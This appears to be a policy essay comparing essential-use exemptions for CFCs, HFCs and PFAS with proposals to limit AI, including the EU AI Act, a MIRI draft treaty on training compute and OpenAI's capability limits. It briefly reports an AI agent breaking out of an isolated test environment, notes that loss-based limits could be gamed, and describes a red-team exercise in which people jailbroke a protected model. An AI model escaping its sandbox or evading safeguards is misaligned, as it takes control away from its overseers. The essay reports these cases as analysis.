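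Losing priority in buying HFCs would normally have brought the sprays under a separate limit on the warming effect of aerosol propellants, which began for most products in January 2025. But the EPA exempted them from that limit indefinitely, because police and soldiers may use pepper spray alongside stun guns and most of the available substitutes can burn. The agency therefore decided that the sprays needed permission to use HFCs but not special help in buying them. Regulators had not had to separate these two questions under the 1978 rules.

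The safety argument is strong for police sprays but much weaker for bear sprays. A manufacturer and a propellant supplier told the EPA that companies already sold products with other propellants, such as bear repellents, for uses where fire was not a concern. The agency exempted the whole category because no single substitute was safe for every use. It had treated electrical cleaners the same way in 1978.

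Inhalers kept their priority because, by August 2025, the FDA had not approved any inhaler with a substitute propellant. One chemical producer said its low-warming gas, HFO-1234ze(E), was available, but clinical trials were still under way. The EPA said that approval of one inhaler would not make its propellant available for all inhalers, because the FDA reviews each product separately.

Another commenter objected to what it called a "green inhaler mandate" and wanted a permanent exemption. The EPA replied that the law limited each renewal to five years and that the rule did not force companies to change propellants. That answer would have been less reassuring for CFCs, because their production had to end.

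The 2026 allocations, in the Federal Register's *Phasedown of Hydrofluorocarbons* (2025), are in units that weight each gas roughly by its warming effect:

| Use | Allowances for 2026 |
|---|---|
| Military | 6.16 million |
| Semiconductors | 2.02 million |
| Inhalers (seven companies) | 1.59 million |
| Boat and trailer foam | 0.01 million |

If inhaler makers used only HFC-134a, their share would be about 1,100 metric tons. The Department of Defense received 63 percent of the total and decides for itself which uses are mission-critical, but the amount it receives is now public. The 1978 military exemption had no published quantity.

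Together these allowances took about 5 percent of the national consumption limit. That limit will halve in 2029, so the same allowances would then take about 11 percent. Under a cap, an exemption leaves less for other users, which gives them a reason to challenge it. The 1978 bans had no such cap, so a deodorant maker gained nothing if the FDA refused to exempt an inhaler.

The EPA also held back 1 million units for 2026, equal to nearly two-thirds of what the inhaler makers had already received, in case a pandemic or another health need raised demand for inhalers. Nobody applied by the April deadline, and the agency shared the reserve among other allowance holders, according to EPA's *Phasedown of Hydrofluorocarbons* (2026). In October 2026 the agency issued the 2027 allowances to the same five uses and set aside another 1 million units, according to EPA's *HFC Allowances*.

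### Applying the test to "forever chemicals"

Policymakers have also turned to the essential-use test for PFAS, a family of thousands of fluorine compounds used in products such as nonstick pans, waterproof clothing and medical devices. People call them "forever chemicals" because they, or the substances they break down into, last so long in the environment. Regulators could spend decades assessing them one at a time.

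Ian Cousins and colleagues (2019) proposed a shortcut in *The concept of essential use for determining when uses of PFASs can be phased out*. They took Decision IV/25 as their model, so the descent here is explicit, and sorted uses into three groups:

- Nonessential uses, such as dental floss and ski wax, which are mainly convenient or profitable.
- Substitutable uses, which do an important job that something else can now do. Most firefighting foams belong here.
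- Essential uses, such as certain medical devices, which are necessary and have no established alternative.

Cousins and colleagues wanted continuing pressure to find alternatives, so that uses in the third group would move into the second.

In April 2024 the European Commission adopted guiding criteria for the "most harmful" chemicals, a broader group than PFAS. A use is essential if it is necessary for health or safety or critical for the functioning of society, and if no acceptable alternative exists. The Commission's examples of what society needs include energy supply, defense, scientific research and the protection of cultural heritage. An alternative can be acceptable even if it performs somewhat less well, provided that society can accept the result. The criteria are guidance and do not ban anything themselves. Five European countries proposed a broad PFAS restriction in 2023 and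 based its exceptions mainly on alternatives and costs, as existing EU chemical law required.

Maine in 2021 and Minnesota in 2023 passed laws that will ban most products with intentionally added PFAS from 2032 unless the state finds the use "currently unavoidable". Both states define this as a use that is essential for health, safety or the functioning of society and for which alternatives are not reasonably available. New Mexico adopted a similar system in 2025 but exempted fluoropolymers, the plastics that coat many nonstick pans.

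Several bans start earlier. Minnesota's ban on PFAS in cookware, cosmetics, dental floss and eight other product groups took effect in January 2025, with no exemption for unavoidable uses. A cookware trade group sued that month, arguing that the ban interfered with interstate commerce, and a federal judge refused in February to suspend the ban. Maine's bans on PFAS in cookware, cosmetics and several other product groups followed in January 2026, but companies could apply for an exemption first.

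The state laws can also conflict with climate policy. They define PFAS as any organic compound with at least one fully fluorinated carbon atom, which covers both HFC-134a and its proposed replacement in inhalers, HFO-1234ze(E). A company making boat foam told the EPA that it had not invested heavily in HFOs, the replacement's family of gases, partly because states might regulate them. The EPA answered in 2025 that the federal government had no single definition of PFAS and had not included HFCs or HFOs in any PFAS restriction. Companies selling in Maine are still subject to that state's law, although it has put off its ban on aerosol propellants until 2040.

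### Who decides what society needs

Chemical industry groups object that officials should not decide which products people need, and that regulators should ban a use only after showing that it poses a real risk. The second objection is to the purpose of the test. Supporters want to use it for chemicals so persistent that waiting for proof of harm from each use could make the damage irreversible. The FDA made a similar argument about CFCs in 1978.

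The first point is only partly right. In *Finding essentiality feasible* (2021), Cousins and colleagues replied that the test judges what the chemical does in the product rather than the product itself, a distinction the EPA had drawn in 1993. Regulators can therefore settle many cases by looking for substitutes, without ranking products such as raincoats and medical devices by importance.

Under laws with an essential-use test, someone still has to decide whether a clearly worse substitute is good enough, such as a raincoat that keeps its wearer dry for two hours instead of six. Maine's 2025 rule is meant to narrow the question to whether losing the product would significantly harm health, prevent people from reducing serious risks, or interrupt daily functions on which society relies. Companies can use evidence to argue that a product meets these criteria, but officials still decide what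 counts as "significantly."

The number of applications may be a harder problem. Countries in the Montreal Protocol handled a few uses a year. *An overview of the uses of per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances (PFAS)* (Glüge et al., 2020) lists more than 200 categories and subcategories of use, covering over 1,400 individual PFAS. A single category may include hundreds of products whose makers need different evidence.

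A petition under the HFC rules needs three years of purchase records, sales figures, research on substitutes and proof that supplies are inadequate. One commenter told the EPA to focus on whether the use was essential and to drop its request for the HFC's share of the product's cost. The agency kept the requirement because it needed to judge whether a substitute would be affordable. Collecting the evidence can take years. One trailer-foam company reported nearly 190 unsuccessful trials of HFOs over almost seven years.

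Supporters of the test suggest deciding easier cases together. In 2022 Monika Roy, Cousins and colleagues recommended first asking whether a chemical's function is necessary, since a regulator can reject a use without comparing substitutes if its function is unnecessary. This would quickly settle decorative uses and those that are purely for convenience, but would not help much with industrial seals or electronics.

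Legislators have often reduced the work more simply, by exempting whole groups of products. When Maine amended its law in 2024, it exempted medical devices, semiconductors, vehicles, aircraft and other product groups without requiring their makers to show that each use was unavoidable. Some of those uses would probably pass the test and others would not. The state avoided thousands of possible applications but gave up the chance to determine which uses would pass.

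## Defining banned and permitted systems in proposals to limit AI

Anyone who wants to ban some artificial intelligence systems and permit others must, like the FDA and the EPA in 1978, describe what they want to stop precisely enough that a company can tell whether its product is legal. The European Union bans particular uses of AI. A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, would ban large training runs, the computations that create an AI model. In November 2026, the leaders of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, proposed limiting how capable AI becomes relative to people.

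### Banned uses in the EU's AI Act

The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, and the bans in Article 5 took effect on 2 February 2025. *AI Challenges for Society and Ethics* (2022) gives the usual argument for such bans, that an application may cause a type or level of harm that nobody should have to accept. The European Commission's 2021 proposal would have banned certain forms of manipulation, exploitation, indiscriminate surveillance and social scoring. The adopted Act lists eight banned practices. One of the additions is a ban on building facial recognition databases by scraping images in bulk from the internet or security cameras.

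Most of the prohibitions in Article 5 of the EU AI Act depend on how a system is used. For example, companies may not sell or use AI "to infer emotions of a natural person" at work or in education, except "for medical or safety reasons". A shop may use the same software to study its customers. The FDA and the EPA also had to distinguish products by use, because hair spray and oven cleaner contained the same gas, CFC-12.

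In its non-binding guidelines of February 2025, the Commission interprets the exception narrowly. It takes "safety" to mean protecting life and health, so an employer can't use the exception to catch thieves. The Commission also applies the bans to general-purpose systems such as chatbots, and expects providers to build in reasonable safeguards against foreseeable prohibited uses.

In Article 5, the rule on police cameras that identify passers-by in real time comes closest to an essential-use exemption. It bans their use unless "strictly necessary" for one of three purposes: finding missing people or the victims of certain crimes, preventing an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and locating suspects in listed serious crimes. A country must first pass a law allowing such use, and a court or independent authority must normally approve each use in advance. The FDA's exemptions were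 looser, since one listing covered every inhaler of its type.

The AI Act does not apply to systems used only for military, defense or national security purposes. In 1978, by contrast, the Department of Defense had to get the EPA's agreement for its exemptions.

### A ban on training runs

MIRI's staff believe companies are likely to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every mental task, before anyone knows how to control it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents a draft treaty to stop this, with the United States and China in charge.

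The draft defines superintelligence as AI so capable "that it could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". No inspector could apply that definition to a model safely, so the working rules count arithmetic. Training adjusts the numbers inside a model over an enormous series of calculations, and the draft measures the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications:

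- Below 10²² FLOP, developers need no approval.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, they must submit their code, their data and an estimate of the computation. Inspectors from both the United States and China must approve the run in writing, and it may use only techniques on an approved list.
- Above 10²⁴, training is illegal.
- Further training of models that existed before the treaty is illegal above 10²³.

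Sixteen of the specialized chips common in 2025 would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP, so a hobbyist would not break the rules by accident. The top limit is lower than the roughly 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in August 2025. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but they say nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it.

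Anyone who exceeds these limits without authorization "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". The EPA similarly presumed, on a smaller scale, that its ban covered any batch of CFCs unless the manufacturer showed otherwise.

The treaty's technical body could grant exemptions, called "carveouts". The draft's examples are medical technology, self-driving cars and tests of a model's safety, and the body's head could add other activities judged to be safe. Some exempt training runs could exceed the top limit under supervision. The draft also bans research that would "materially advance toward ASI", meaning superintelligence, or make violations harder to detect. It permits and encourages research on particular applications, such as drug discovery and climate modeling.

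To get any of these exemptions, a developer would have to show that a system was safe, but not that it was important or that nothing else could do the job. The FDA's test was nearly the reverse, since the agency took the harm from CFCs as given and judged whether a product's benefits justified it.

### Limits on how capable a model may be

The idea of directly limiting AI capability gained ground in the autumn of 2026. In *Does intelligence need a hard cap?*, Newton (2026) reported in October that this idea had dominated The Curve, an annual conference of AI executives, officials and nonprofit leaders.

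On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed a measure that companies could share in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. A language model gives a probability to every possible next fragment of text. Its loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the fragment that came next, and its perplexity is *e* raised to that loss. A model that always gave the right fragment a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit on capability would be a minimum permitted perplexity.

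Eight days later, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, signed by its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman. It proposed "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", which could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve. A company would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each limit. OpenAI argued that only shared rules would keep cautious companies from falling behind. It also said it had temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models in September, when an AI agent broke out of an isolated test environment.

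Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, noted that the essay does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, called the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is unfair to the principle, which would require a company to stop at each limit until it had shown its safeguards, but it is accurate for December 2026, when the proposal would have stopped nothing.

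On 4 December Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, published his company's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures. But Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, argued that a limit based on loss would miss much of what makes models capable, be easy to game, and push companies toward more reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning is a later stage of training, in which a model learns to write code or solve science problems by trial and reward. Loss measures the model before that stage, so a company that had reached the limit could keep making its model more capable.

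The EPA's 1978 definition had a similar gap, which kept noise horns and dusters legal. The gap would be a bigger problem for AI. No company switched from making deodorant to making noise horns to escape the spray ban, but AI companies already use reinforcement learning and could do more of it.

### Where the ozone rules enter the debate

Several writers on AI cite the ozone rules, mainly as evidence that countries can agree to give up a technology. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) uses the CFC phaseout as a precedent for a worldwide moratorium on advanced models that an international body has not authorized. It describes the phaseout as a shift from CFCs to safer HFCs, but omits the hydrocarbons and hand pumps that replaced most American CFC sprays and the later limits on HFCs.

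*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes the success of the Montreal Protocol to a clear scientific consensus, known alternatives and financial help for poorer countries. It considers AI a harder case because development is faster, more kinds of organization take part and the competitive stakes are more immediate. The scientific consensus was clearer for the 1987 treaty than for the American ban, which the agencies issued before anyone had observed the ozone loss. The ban therefore shows that a government can restrict a product such as hair spray on the basis of a contested forecast.

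Scher and colleagues cite the American law that carried out the Montreal Protocol as a precedent for restricting private companies in order to meet a treaty commitment. Their draft mostly follows the model of arms control, as does *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), an earlier draft of a moratorium.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, makes the most detailed use of the ozone case. The 1985 Vienna Convention committed countries to research and left binding limits to a later protocol. Finke recommends a similar two-stage treaty for AI, but with limits that apply from the start and only the conditions for relaxing them left for later, because AI progress is fast and exponential, while ozone depletion was slow and roughly linear.

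### Four features compared

Comparing the AI texts with the 1978 exemptions goes further than these arguments, and what follows is analysis.

| | 1978 spray bans | EU AI Act, Article 5 | Scher and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object of the ban | A gas doing a defined job | A use | A training run above a set size, and some research | A level of capability |
| Default | Banned unless listed | Allowed unless listed | Free below 10²² FLOP, by approval up to 10²⁴, banned above that without a carveout | Allowed up to a limit, then on hold |
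| Burden of proof | Company seeking an exemption | Regulator, except that police must show necessity | Developer, above 10²² FLOP | Developer, at each limit |
| Review | No schedule at the FDA; the EPA promised one | Commission reviews the list yearly | Technical body, subject to an American or Chinese veto | Limits loosen as safeguards improve |

Training size is the AI measure most like the 1978 definition, because an inspector with access to the chips can count operations, much as a chemist can test a gas for hydrogen. But a pound of CFC-12 does the same damage to ozone in any year, while Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that took 10²⁴ FLOP to train, the most the draft allows, would take 10²² a little over four years later, and its developer would need no approval. This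 is why the draft also bans research. The FDA and the EPA never had to restrict research on propellants, and better propellants made the ban easier to keep.

The 1978 rules, the MIRI draft and Article 5 of the EU AI Act all allow most things, and they differ mainly in how large a group they ban by default. The 1978 rules covered only CFC propellants and banned every use of them that was not listed as exempt. The MIRI draft likewise does not restrict small models. Article 5 keeps the banned group very small, so a harmful use that nobody foresaw stays legal until legislators add it.

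In 1978 a company had to prove that it had no substitute for a CFC, which it could do by testing other propellants and reporting the results. An AI developer would have to prove that a model will not do something dangerous, and testing is weaker evidence of that. Finke describes an experiment in which people spent 3,000 hours trying to make a protected model give harmful answers, and none found a method that worked on all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days.

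Reviews under the AI proposals are also meant to shrink the ban, whereas a review of the 1978 exemptions would have shortened the list of permitted uses as substitutes appeared. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions once researchers have a record of solving control problems over several years and agree that the methods work. Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organization would write the conditions for relaxing it. If the countries cannot accept those conditions, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end.

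The designs differ in what happens if nobody updates the rules. The FDA's unused exemption for contraceptive foams lasted until 2003 because nobody removed it. Under the MIRI draft, inaction would leave the ban in place, since either the United States or China could block a change. Under Finke's plan, it would end the ban. Treaty designers should probably decide whether they would rather risk a ban that lasts too long or one that ends too soon.

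### The 1978 test applied to protein design

Suppose a law banned large AI models unless they passed the FDA's three-part test, and two developers applied. One has a narrow model, trained only on proteins, that designs new proteins to attach to a chosen target, such as part of a virus. The other has a general model that can do the same work and also write software, give legal advice and hold a conversation.

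The application for the general model clearly fails the test because the narrow model is a technically feasible alternative. The request for a lidocaine spray failed in much the same way, because nobody had ruled out a swab. The value of new medicines does not affect the decision, because the regulator asks what generality adds to protein design, as the FDA asked what the propellant added to a cytology fixative. The developer could fairly reply that only a general model can also read the research literature, choose the target and plan the laboratory work, but would have to show that this matters. The maker of the wound powder could not show that an even coating affected the result.

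The narrow model might also have some trouble. Laboratories can find useful proteins without AI by making and screening many variants, and the model's developer would have to explain why that is not good enough. The developer also could not yet point to an approved medicine, so it would need something like the FDA's easier route for drugs still in trials.

So far the test works without anyone having to predict how dangerous either model is, but that is also its main weakness. The test fails in three cases.

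Exempting an AI model for one use does not confine it to that use. A migraine inhaler can't be turned into a can of hair spray, but a general model exempted for protein design could still do its other tasks. If the model runs only on the developer's computers, the developer can restrict what customers ask of it, and could collect statements of intended use, as CFC manufacturers did. Once people can download a model, nobody can enforce the restriction. Scher and colleagues concede this problem for powerful models already published, and would limit only their further training.

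The third condition, on the size of the release, has no obvious equivalent for AI. A regulator could count copies of a model, users or computation, but none of these measures danger the way tons of CFC measured damage to ozone.

The 1978 test also assumed that a product's harm was separate from its benefit. An inhaler's ozone damage had nothing to do with how well it treated asthma. But an AI model that is better at designing medicines may also be better at designing toxins, so strong evidence of benefit could also be evidence of danger.

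The MIRI draft treats the two models differently, encouraging drug discovery while banning the general model, however useful, if its training exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP. But training compute is not an exact measure of generality. ESM3, a protein model that EvolutionaryScale announced in 2024, took slightly more than 10²⁴ FLOP by the company's own figure, so a successor of the same size would need a carveout.

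### When one system could be enough

The biggest difference between CFCs and AI is how the harm adds up. Each exempt inhaler released a little gas, and one unnecessary FDA exemption thinned the ozone layer very slightly. The bans succeeded even though exempt and excluded sprays kept releasing CFCs for years.

Critics of exemptions for advanced AI fear the consequences of a single mistake. Scher and colleagues write that the creation of superintelligence "cannot be allowed to happen even once". The nuclear nonproliferation treaty is generally credited with limiting the number of nuclear states, although a few more countries got the bomb. They argue that a superintelligence treaty that worked equally well would have failed. The same reasoning makes a ban in one country much less useful. The American spray ban helped the ozone layer even while other countries kept using CFCs, but Scher and colleagues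 estimate that an American pause on AI would gain around six months before a Chinese company caught up.

This breaks the third condition because small risks add up. Suppose, for illustration, that each exempt system had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, independently of the others. Any single exemption would look negligible, but a thousand of them would carry a total risk of about 9.5 percent. The FDA's later test of whether releases were "cumulatively" significant would catch this in principle. In practice, the test would be harder to apply to AI than to aerosols. The FDA knew how much gas was in a can, but nobody knows the probability that one AI system will cause a catastrophe to within a factor of a hundred.

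Some people who don't want a ban share this fear. The OpenAI essay warns that even if AI is perfectly aligned, meaning its goals match people's, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

One reply is that most exemptions would be for systems nowhere near superintelligence. A self-driving car is not going to escape human control, so the argument applies to errors close to the limit and is not a reason to refuse exemptions in general. The MIRI draft is consistent with this, since it has carveouts. But nobody knows where the limit should be, which is why the draft sets a low one.

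Another reply is that many AI harms do add up gradually. Each school that monitors its pupils' emotions harms those pupils, and a regulator who wrongly allows one school to do so has made a limited mistake. The essential-use test suits harms like these, which Article 5 addresses, much better than it suits superintelligence.

Some people would rather prepare for dangerous AI than ban it, for example by improving defenses against cyberattacks. Scher and colleagues respond that attackers may get new abilities before the defenses are ready, and that some weapons, possibly including biological ones, may be too hard to defend against. Their argument is persuasive for particular weapons, but whether it justifies stopping general AI depends on how likely the worst outcome is, and experts disagree widely about that.

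### The cost of a default ban

The public lost little from the 1978 bans because most CFC sprays already had substitutes. Opponents of a default ban on general AI argue that the public would lose much more from it. The OpenAI essay calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" and cites faster scientific research, new medical treatments and better defenses against cyberattacks. It also says that competition gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. OpenAI sells general models, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the benefits it lists are real.

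An essential-use list can't exempt uses that nobody has thought of yet, because someone has to ask for each exemption. This hardly mattered for spray cans, because people knew what they wanted from them, but it matters a great deal for a general technology like AI, whose users keep finding new things to do with it. A list would also tend to protect established industries with lawyers, as the EPA's broad exemptions for electrical and aircraft sprays did.

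Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty would give up beneficial AI, surrender the American lead, hurt industry and financial markets, and create powers that an authoritarian government could abuse. They argue that racing toward superintelligence is riskier overall. They also think the present course is more likely to end in authoritarian rule, because between one and ten people might control superintelligence. Their treaty would let people keep using existing models, so the benefits lost would be those of better models.

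The benefits forgone by limiting AI grow with time. Finke notes that this loss is why most proposals to limit AI include a way for the limits to end. He thinks a ban on specified capabilities might one day make this unnecessary, since it would target the danger directly. For example, countries could prohibit systems that copy themselves without human help. But nobody has yet defined levels of capability in a way that developers could not evade, and governments would disagree about which capabilities are too valuable to ban.
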